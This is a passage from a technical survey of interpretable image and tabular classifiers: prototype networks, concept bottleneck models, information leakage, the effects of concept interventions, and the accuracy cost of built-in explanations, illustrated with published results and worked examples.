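Xu-Darme and colleagues criticised ProtoPNet's rectangles in 2023 and proposed other ways of tracing a similarity back to the pixels. Schlinge and colleagues used one of these, Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which works backwards through the backbone's layers. They tested it by adding noise outside the area it highlighted. If that area contains everything relevant, the similarity should hardly change. The highlighting worked best for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's prototypes responded to wider regions than the method showed. A stricter test would remove whole body parts, which is possible with FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated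 birds.

All of these highlighting methods are post-hoc, so they can be wrong in the same ways as other post-hoc explanations. A prototype network computes the weighted sum as part of classifying an image, but the rectangle that makes the sum understandable is added afterwards.

### Classifying birds with pieces of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a ProtoViT bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. They first trained the network normally. Then, for each prototype, they found the car patch with the most similar vector and replaced the prototype with that vector. After these replacements, they trained the network a little more. They also tried patches from 13 bird species missing from the original data. The table shows the accuracy on bird photographs.

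| Backbone | Original prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny (the smallest) | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the best backbone, comparing birds with cars worked as well as comparing them with unfamiliar birds, and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The car collection is several times larger than the set of unfamiliar birds, which gives it more chances of a close match. In one correct prediction, the most important evidence was the resemblance between a bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

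The high accuracy has two possible explanations. Some car patches may have vectors very close to those of bird parts, perhaps because they share a colour or a simple shape. Baniecki and Biecek found blue birds matched with blue cars and black wings with black car doors. Alternatively, the final weights may have adapted during the extra training. A vector's distances to any large set of fixed points give a good deal of information about its position, so a network may be able to classify birds using reference points unrelated to birds.

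Both probably contributed. When Baniecki and Biecek randomly divided the car photographs among the bird species and let each prototype use only its own species' share, accuracy was between 68.6% and 77.1%, so finding close matches seems to matter. They acknowledge that the roles of similarity and the final weights still need to be separated.

In either case, high accuracy does not show that a network's prototypes look like the things they match. The calculation uses only vectors, so it works equally well when the attached pictures make no sense to a person. The experiment makes the original bird prototypes weaker evidence than they appear, though it does not show that they were arbitrary, since they came from birds of the right species. When a user sees one bird's head next to another, the pairing looks convincing whether the network responded to the head's shape or only to a patch of blue.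 Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. HIVE, an earlier study of visual explanations, examined it with human participants.

They conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". That seems too strong, because a developer can still inspect the weighted sum and test what each prototype responds to, for example by turning a bird's blue feathers grey in an image and checking whether the similarity falls. But their results do show that a developer needs to run such tests before trusting the pictures.

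PIP-Net cannot be manipulated this way because it has no stored vectors to replace. But Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls its training can plant a trigger that changes predictions without appearing in the explanation.

### How many prototypes fix a prediction

An explanation can't show every prototype in a network that has 2,000 of them, so ProtoPNet's explanations usually show the few with the highest similarity. Soria and colleagues ask whether those few are enough to guarantee the prediction, which extends the idea of an abductive explanation from pixels to the network's internal features.

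For the penguin, an explanation with one prototype would be "royal's beak, similarity 8". A reader can infer from it that the other similarities are at most 8, but nothing more about them. Suppose a second photograph has the same similarity to the royal's beak, but 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for the emperor's neck patch, with the rest unchanged. Its emperor total is 137 and its royal total is still 115. The same explanation applies to both photographs, although the network classifies them differently.

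Adding the second-highest prototype, the emperor's neck patch at 3, makes the explanation sufficient, because the remaining three similarities can then be at most 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the similarities are 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the black and white body and 0 for the crests, and royal still wins by 95 to 81. The explanation has to include this evidence for the other species so that the user knows how weak it was.

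Real networks have many more classes to rule out. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets and added prototypes in order of similarity until the prediction was certain. The table gives the average number needed for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Prototypes in the network | Needed for correct predictions | Needed for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 8.8 | None in the sample |
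| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

On average, ten prototypes gave a sufficient explanation only for the digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations for their models are misleading. A sufficient explanation for a bird would be hard to use, however, because it would have 217 pairs of patches, more than anyone can take in.

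They also tried using the geometry of the vectors to reduce the number of distances needed. Suppose a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B. The patch must then be between 4 and 6 from B, so its similarity to B can't exceed about 0.06. Knowing a patch's distance to one prototype can therefore limit its possible distances to many others. This method needed an average of 671 of the 98,000 possible distances for correct bird predictions, but all 98,000 for wrong ones. The 217 prototypes in the table correspond to more than 10,000 distances, because each has to be compared with all 49 patches.

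These numbers may overstate the problem. The method accounts for every combination of similarities within the limits, including some that no photograph could produce, so a shorter explanation might be enough for all real images. The researchers also had to widen some limits to allow for rounding errors in the software. An incomplete explanation can still be useful. The royal's beak did contribute 80 of the 115 points, so citing it does not mislead a user who knows the list is partial.

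An unusually long explanation may be a sign that the network is making a mistake, so a hospital could send such cases to a specialist without anyone reading the explanation.

### Measuring the quality of prototypes

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four image datasets, using 22 measures and the same type of backbone. Their set-up made most of the models 5 to 10 points less accurate on birds and cars than in the original papers, so the results show how the designs behave in less than ideal conditions.

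One measure counts the active prototypes in an image, meaning those whose similarity is more than a tenth of the highest. PIP-Net had about 70 on every dataset, so whether it is simpler than the other networks depends on how many they have. For birds, the average was 1,348 for ProtoPNet, 168 for ProtoPool and 68 for PIP-Net. On a dataset with ten kinds of animal, the averages were 16, 3 and 71.

The count also doesn't account for the final weights. In the bird version of ProtoPNet, 99.3% of the weights were practically zero, so on average only about 14 prototypes contribute meaningfully to each species' total. A user could reasonably check 14, but the prediction depends on which of 200 totals is highest. This is also why Soria and colleagues needed so many prototypes to guarantee the prediction.

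The least encouraging result is that, in all three networks, prototypes often matched different body parts in different bird photographs. Schlinge and colleagues measured this using the body-part positions included in the bird data, and PIP-Net did slightly better than the other two. A prototype that appears to represent a beak in one photograph may match a wing or a piece of sky in another. They also infer that ProtoPNet's background prototypes mattered to its predictions, because removing them reduced its accuracy on birds from 70.2% to 69.1%. This is weak evidence, since the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs.

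*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoScore, a framework that combines several measures into one score, mainly for networks that classify time series such as sensor readings. It does not score completeness, on the grounds that a prototype network's explanation is equivalent to the model. That is true only for someone who examines every similarity and weight, not just the top few. ProtoScore also uses the network's internal vectors, so it can't detect when inputs with close vectors look nothing alike, as with the headlight and the bird's eye.

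*Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) tackles that mismatch with a network that uses whole training images as prototypes. The network compares the input with the stored images, blends the closest ones into its internal description of the input, and repeats the comparison several times. It then uses the result to predict the label and reconstruct the picture. Reconstruction should discourage the network from matching images that share only a feature useful for the label. Training also encourages the network to rely on about three prototypes at a time, which would make a short explanation more nearly complete.

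Kim and Ha measured whether the prototypes resemble the input, using two standard measures of how similar images look to people. Their network did 17% better than ProtoPFormer on average over five datasets. They also trained networks on broad categories and checked whether the prototypes matched the input's finer category, which the networks had never seen. On this test, their network scored about twice as high as ProtoPFormer. The test is especially relevant to medicine because a prototype from the wrong subtype of a disease could mislead a doctor even if the broad diagnosis is correct.

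Better resemblance does not ensure that the explanation is faithful. The network ranks the prototypes it shows by how active they are after the final round of comparison, but its prediction uses their activity in the earlier rounds. The two agree only if the activity has stopped changing by then. Kim and Ha's measures of explanation quality do not test whether the prototypes shown are enough to guarantee the prediction. The prototypes are whole images, so a doctor can see which past case the network matched but not which part of the new image caused the match.

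## How concept bottlenecks predict through named concepts

With a prototype network, the user has to work out what two matching patches have in common. A concept bottleneck model, the second built-in approach, instead predicts concepts that people named in advance, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and computes the label from those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this idea after networks trained directly from image to label had overtaken earlier versions in accuracy. Its method adapts almost any neural network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

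### Three ways to train the two parts

The concept predictor g turns an input x into a list of concept values, and the label predictor f turns those values into the final prediction, f(g(x)). Training requires examples with both a label y and concept labels c. People usually supply the concept labels, although some later methods get them from other AI models. After training, the model needs only the input.

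Let L_C be the loss for wrong concepts and L_Y the loss for wrong labels. Koh and colleagues compare three training methods:

- Independent training fits g by minimising Σ L_C(g(x), c), and separately fits f to the true concepts by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's outputs by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both parts together by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

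The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter in joint training. A λ close to 0 gives an ordinary network, and a very large λ gives a model close to the sequential one. Only joint training lets errors in the predicted label change the concept values.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. For the knees, the model predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For the birds, it predicts which of 200 species is shown, using 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour. The table compares these models with a standard network that ignores the concepts. The knee figures are root mean square errors, which are similar to average errors but give large errors more weight.

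| Model | Knee grade error | Birds misnamed | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

Joint training did slightly better than the standard network on knees and slightly worse on birds. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the knee data to match the standard network. The knee task favours concept bottlenecks because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade.

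The concept models also learned from labels that the standard network never received. Koh and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary network to predict the concepts as a side task, without passing its final prediction through them. Its error was 0.425 on knees and 16.2% on birds. The joint model still did slightly better than this network on knees but was 3.7 percentage points worse on birds.

The standard network's concept errors in the table come from linear probes, simple models trained afterwards to predict a concept from the network's internal features. This post-hoc method was clearly less accurate than training the network on the concepts from the start. A probe also doesn't show how to change the network's features so that only one concept changes, so a developer can't easily test whether that concept affects the prediction.

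### Correcting a bone spur

In a concept bottleneck, that test is easy. A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value by hand and recomputes the label.

Suppose a simple label predictor gives the arthritis grade as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spur, with both concepts on a scale from 0 to 3. For one x-ray, the concept predictor outputs 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spur, so the predicted grade is 1.4. The radiologist recognises the supposed spur as an imaging artefact and changes its value to 0. The label predictor then gives 0.6. This is also a counterfactual explanation, because it shows what grade the model would have predicted without the bone spur.

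Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of 0.16 when an independently trained label predictor received all ten true concepts. Most of the knee model's error therefore comes from misreading the x-ray, which a radiologist can correct.

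The independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct, because its label predictor had learned from true concepts. Corrections made a joint model with λ set to 0.01 slightly worse, because its concept values had drifted away from the true concepts. They also helped less when the knee model's label predictor was linear, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain.

Correcting the bird models was more complicated because the label predictor in the sequential and joint versions receives logits, which have no natural value for "certainly present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups of related concepts. A joint model that used probabilities instead of logits responded better to corrections, but without them it misclassified 22.4%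 of birds, compared with 19.9% for the joint model with logits.

These gains were measured with perfect corrections, and no radiologists or birdwatchers took part. A concept intervention also changes only a value inside the model, so it is not recourse. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which can help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for swelling can improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

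### The right concept from the wrong evidence

Low concept error shows that a model usually predicts the concepts correctly. It doesn't show whether the model detects them from the right evidence, or whether the label depends only on them. A network could predict a bone spur because of a hospital's marker in the corner of the x-ray, and it would often be right if that hospital's patients had more bone spurs.

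Margeloiu and colleagues used heatmaps to examine which parts of a photograph the model used to predict each bird concept. For "wing pattern", the heatmap covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" it missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often had similar heatmaps for the same photograph. A user who saw only one heatmap might conclude that the model had used the right part of the image.

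However, the heatmaps may be wrong, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to concept models. The concept predictor is usually a large neural network, so anyone who wants to know how it detects a bone spur faces the black-box problem again.

The bird labels may be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, by majority vote, to remove errors in the original annotations. A network that recognised the species from its bill could then predict all 112 concepts correctly, including the leg colour of a bird whose legs are outside the image. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that researchers should also test datasets with separate labels for each image before concluding that concept models cannot learn from the right evidence. The knee images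 are labelled separately.

Concepts can still make a model less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto a different type of background for training, then changed the pairings for the test. The standard network misnamed 62.7% of the birds, and the joint model misnamed 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training. But the joint model's concept error was 6.9%, about twice its concept error on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on how the images change.

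### How a concept value can carry a hidden signal

Suppose a network classifies photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, using only the concept "fur". All the animals have fur, so a label predictor that received only "present" would be right half the time. But the concept predictor outputs 0.99 for cats and 0.90 for dogs. A person would read both values as "present", yet the label predictor can always be right by answering "cat" above 0.95 and "dog" below it.

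This is leakage, which means that the concept's numerical value carries information beyond the named concept. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example with fur and tails.

Joint training encourages this code. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the fur value from 0.99 to 0.90 for dogs adds 0.095 to each dog's concept loss, or about 0.048 per image on average. Guessing between two equally common labels gives a label loss of 0.693 per image, which the code reduces almost to zero. The code therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 14. If the value for dogs were 0.98 instead of 0.90, the code would lower the total loss until λ was well over 100.

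Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. Suppose a dog's fur value is only 0.40 because the photograph is dark. The label predictor still outputs "dog" because 0.40 is below 0.95. A user who corrects "fur" to 1 changes the output to "cat".

In this example, the fur value contains information about the label, which researchers call task leakage. Inter-concept leakage occurs when one concept's value contains information about another concept beyond any real connection between the two. If the fur value also varied with tail length, a user who corrected "fur" would unknowingly erase information about the tail.

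### Measuring leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two scores that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025. Both depend on mutual information, I(a; b), which is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The total uncertainty about b is its entropy, H(b). For a true concept cᵢ, its predicted value ĉᵢ and the label y, the scores are

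task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

inter-concept leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √[H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)])

In the cat and dog example, the label has one bit of uncertainty. The true concept removes none of it and the fur value removes all of it, so task leakage is 1, the maximum. For continuous values, researchers must estimate these quantities from samples.

Moreau and colleagues found a real example in a model that sorts news articles. Early in training, the value for "athletic performance" was correctly highest for sports articles. But it also differed systematically between articles about food, music and technology, which don't obviously differ in athletic performance.

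*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses another measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. For the cats and dogs, this surplus would be 50 percentage points. A surplus is strong evidence of leakage, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, because a model with leakage may predict its concepts so badly that its accuracy stays below the best achievable from the true concepts.

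### The evidence from 2021 and 2022

Margeloiu and colleagues tested knee models that had only one concept each. A label predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts, so their single concept value evidently carried much more information than its name suggested. The errors of the sequential and independent models were much closer to those of the predictor given true values.

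Concept bottlenecks can leak information even under sequential training, where the concept predictor never receives the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were always false, so the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

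The concept predictor's output for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and this distance varies with the digit's shape. The label predictor learned to use that variation, even though the concept predictor was not trained to convey it.

In another experiment, three independent yes/no concepts determined the label by majority vote, but the model had only two of them. Using only the true values of two concepts, the best possible AUC is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two concept values also carried information about the missing third. Such leakage misleads anyone who uses a concept model to learn about the world. If a model's "tremor" value predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremor itself may still be a poor predictor.

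Rounding every concept to 0 or 1, which researchers call using hard concepts, can reduce leakage but does not always eliminate it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding reduced accuracy to about 50% on tasks whose concepts were uninformative, as it should. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together describe an image fairly well. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns of leakage through irrelevant hard concepts.

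Hard concepts usually lower accuracy too. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes this to training the two parts separately, so that neither can adapt to the other. Havasi and colleagues add that the concept list may omit something relevant, and that a model that predicts each concept separately cannot represent relationships between concepts, such as fur and scales excluding each other. To capture these relationships, they predict the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones.

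To make up for omissions, they add a side channel, a small set of unnamed yes/no concepts that the model learns by itself. They also define a completeness score,

I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. It is 0 for the cats and dogs and 1 for a complete list. The side channel doesn't explain what the missing information is, but it lets users know that something is missing, and the model can also make predictions without it.

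### A bottleneck that the training never required

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the standard training objective. The concept loss requires the concept to be recoverable from its unit, but it doesn't prevent the unit from encoding other information. In principle, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

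The proposed minimal concept bottleneck adds a loss for any difference between a unit's value and the value predicted from the true concept alone. For a yes/no concept, training pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the cat and dog example, the fur unit would then have the same target for both animals.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant attributes out of the concept list and measured how much information about them remained in the model's internal values. The table shows the share of uncertainty about the omitted attributes that these values removed, beyond what the true concepts explain. The minimal version uses the strictest setting.

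| Dataset | Hidden information, standard network | Hidden information, concept bottleneck | Hidden information, minimal version | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, minimal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple 3D shapes | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
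| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the named concepts revealed little about an object's shape, yet the ordinary concept model identified the shape almost perfectly. This is alarming because someone who read the model's list of concepts would learn almost nothing about how it did so. The minimal version, which had little besides those concepts to go on, was right only 24.9% of the time on the robot-arm images.

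The effects are smaller in the other rows. On birds and animals, even the standard network retained little of the hidden information, and the strict version was only a few points less accurate. On the everyday objects, the new loss barely reduced the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing it completely is difficult for varied images.

They also found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary concept model's error. Concept embedding models, which use a vector of numbers for each concept, sometimes retained more hidden information than a network with no concepts.

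Other remedies can reduce accuracy less when the concepts are informative. Moreau and colleagues added a penalty for task leakage when training their news models, which had 195 concepts and four categories. In one comparison, the penalty cut task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Their complete method, which also uses a more flexible label predictor, was the only one of four methods that consistently improved as they corrected more concepts.

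Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can affect which labels. In their clothing model, "T-shirt" depends directly only on the concept "tops". This blocks leakage through irrelevant concepts, but someone has to specify the connections or find them in the data.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage entirely is a mistake. Concept lists are usually incomplete in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. If a list for classifying animals omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may fail to recognise reptiles. It can become accurate only by getting the missing information elsewhere.

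Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means the extra information covers what the image reveals about the label but the concepts do not. Localisation means information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a user changes in an intervention. To encourage both, the paper adds an intervention loss, which is the label error after replacing every concept with its true value.

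The main example is a bird model with only 22 of the 112 concepts and 500 extra unnamed units. Trained with the intervention loss, this leaky model was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with no extra units. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model kept improving as it received more corrections. Without the intervention loss, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

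The leaky model also seemed to use the concepts in a similar way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights in the two label predictors. On average, the predictors shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the intervention loss, they shared only 2.0.

These results disprove the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions, but they are weaker evidence that the model is still interpretable. The five largest weights may match while hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed units determine the prediction in a close case. The side channel in this example is also less deceptive than a code hidden in the value for "fur", because it is openly declared and a user of the bird model can at least know that 500 units have no explanation.

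Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and be much less accurate. That is reasonable for someone who wants help identifying birds, but less reassuring for a developer looking for a shortcut, because an unnamed unit is an obvious place for one. The paper accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate and does not try to refute them, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks.

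### When a partial correction makes things worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, do not guarantee safe interventions. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, correcting a concept can increase the error by any chosen amount. The conditions describe what information the model stores but don't control how the label predictor responds when a user changes part of it.

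The knee example shows how a correction can make a prediction worse. Suppose a patient's true grade is 1.4, but the concept predictor misses a bone spur that should have a value of 2. The formula's output is then 0.8 too low, but an unnamed unit adds the missing 0.8, so the prediction is right. When the radiologist corrects the spur's value, the model counts the spur twice and predicts 2.2.

The intervention loss discourages this, because it penalises errors that remain after someone corrects every concept. But a radiologist may correct only one or two. Suppose the model has no unnamed unit, and it overestimates narrowing as 2 instead of 1 and underestimates the spur as 0.5 instead of 2. The errors cancel, so the predicted grade is still 1.4. Correcting only the spur raises the grade to 2.0, which is a worse prediction than if the radiologist had changed nothing, even though the correction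 is right. Correcting the narrowing as well brings the grade back to 1.4.

Verghese and colleagues looked for this problem in bird models trained on 80 different sets of 50 concepts. They corrected each model's concepts in 512 random orders and checked whether the average loss ever rose above its starting level. In models trained with the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting level at some point.

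That figure overstates the problem because it counts any rise, however small. The largest rise in each order averaged 0.0054, whereas correcting every concept raised the loss by 0.0198 in models trained without the intervention loss. However, these are averages over many photographs, and a small average rise can include large errors on a few of them.

A further training penalty, for any single correction that increases the loss, reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst rise to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. So training can control much of the harm, as Espinosa Zarlenga had hoped, but corrections were riskiest when the concept list was least complete, which is also when the case for leakage is strongest. The orders tested were random, whereas a radiologist would start with the concepts that look wrong, so a hospital would need to test the corrections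 its own staff are likely to make.

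## What built-in explanations cost in accuracy and labels

Rudin argues that when data has meaningful features, a model doesn't have to give up accuracy to be interpretable, though people often assume it does. Part of her argument is that very different models often fit the same data about equally well.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest achievable:

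R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the set of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the model in F with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains the models in F whose error is close to that of f*. Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set is large, it probably includes a model simple enough for people to read.

For example, the bank's loan rule approves applicants who have a high income and either a clean record or collateral. A simpler rule that approves everyone with a high income would differ only on high earners with neither a clean record nor collateral. They make up one in eight applicants when the features are independent. If high earners nearly always have collateral, that share might be one in a hundred, and the simpler rule would agree with the bank's on 99% of applicants.

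The refused applicant belongs to the other 1%, and the simpler rule would approve her. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate and still give the same person different decisions. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs point out that equally accurate models can also produce contradictory attributions for the same input, and they count this against post-hoc methods.

Rudin's argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a simple, accurate model exists. The argument seems strongest when the outcome is noisy. Nobody can predict exactly who will repay a loan, so simple and complex models soon reach the same limit on accuracy. But a clear photograph of a bird usually contains enough information to identify the species, so a complex model has much more room to improve on a simple one.

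*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that the ones that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train. It calls this extra training time an "interpretability tax".

### Small gaps on tables

The usual interpretable competitor on tabular data is a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

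score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A person can see the whole model by plotting every curve. The loan rule fits this form exactly. An applicant gets two points for a high income and one each for a clean record and collateral, and anyone with at least three points is approved.

Models with built-in explanations often lose little or no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from small decision trees, with TabICL, a large pretrained network for tables. The two scored 0.843 and 0.844, respectively. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network, matched XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on two datasets and did slightly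 worse on three others.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap, with an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. It still recommends keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards, because predictors built from the explanations performed nearly as well as the black box. That is a reasonable answer to Rudin on average performance. A developer checking whether a classifier relies on a shortcut would still worry, because a fault that affects only a few cases barely changes an average.

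These results may not carry over to images and text. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that each column of a table is a distinct variable, and that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on such data. Deep networks usually do best where data is plentiful. A pixel of an x-ray has no fixed meaning, because it may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Interpretable image models therefore rely on a deep backbone to extract meaningful features. A fair comparison uses models that share a backbone and differ only in what comes after it.

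### Adding concepts to a trained network

Concept bottlenecks also require extra labels. The bird dataset has 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, which comes to almost 3.7 million annotations. For medical images, the annotators would often have to be specialists.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid most of this work by adding concepts to a network that someone has already trained. Their method has four steps:

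1. For each concept, collect 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. The images can come from a different dataset.
2. Run the images through the backbone and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of feature vectors. The direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's vector, c.
3. For a new image with features f(x), calculate the concept's value as f(x)·c / ‖c‖². If the features are (3, 1) and the concept vector is (1, 1), the value is 4/2 = 2.
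4. Keep the backbone and concept vectors fixed, and train a sparse linear predictor from the concept values to the labels.

Eight concepts were enough to build a model for skin lesions, so the method needed at most 800 labelled images. The table compares the resulting models with ordinary classifiers on the same backbones. The last column shows results with a residual path, a second predictor that uses the backbone's features directly and adds its output to the concept predictor's.

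| Task | Measure | Original | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Objects in scenes (COCO-Stuff) | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Birds | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
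| Skin lesions (ISIC) | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The concept-only models nearly matched the originals on the first skin dataset but did substantially worse on the second, where the score dropped from 0.821 to 0.736. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that the models match on both. The gap was largest on CIFAR-100, probably because its 170 general concepts could not separate similar classes.

### What the residual path gives up

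The residual recovered most of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, so it must have changed the prediction for at least 16% of the images. The concepts alone do not explain those predictions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the residual last, with the concept predictor fixed, so a user can remove it and recover the concept-only model. They report that the residual mostly corrects wrong predictions and leaves confident ones unchanged, but acknowledge that it may outweigh the concepts when these are inadequate.

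Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a score for this dependence. They run the model normally, then again with the residual path's output replaced by something that does not depend on the input. The score is the share of inputs whose predicted class stays the same. For 1,000 test inputs, the inequality they cite gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, although their example gives 2.

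They found that leading models of this kind, when trained only for accuracy, depended heavily on their residual paths. Adding a training penalty for disagreement between the two runs reduced that dependence and made the models respond better to concept interventions. A model can still have a fault when its score is high. If a shortcut in the residual path changes 3% of predictions, the score could be 97%, so the developer should also look at the cases that changed.

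A model may need the residual path even when its concepts contain all the relevant information. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express that rule, so a linear label predictor has to get the answer from the residual. A small neural network could learn the rule from the concepts alone, but it would be harder to read. Debot and Marra therefore treat using only meaningful inputs and combining inputs in a readable way as separate properties, either of which a model can have without the other.

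### A replacement for the original model

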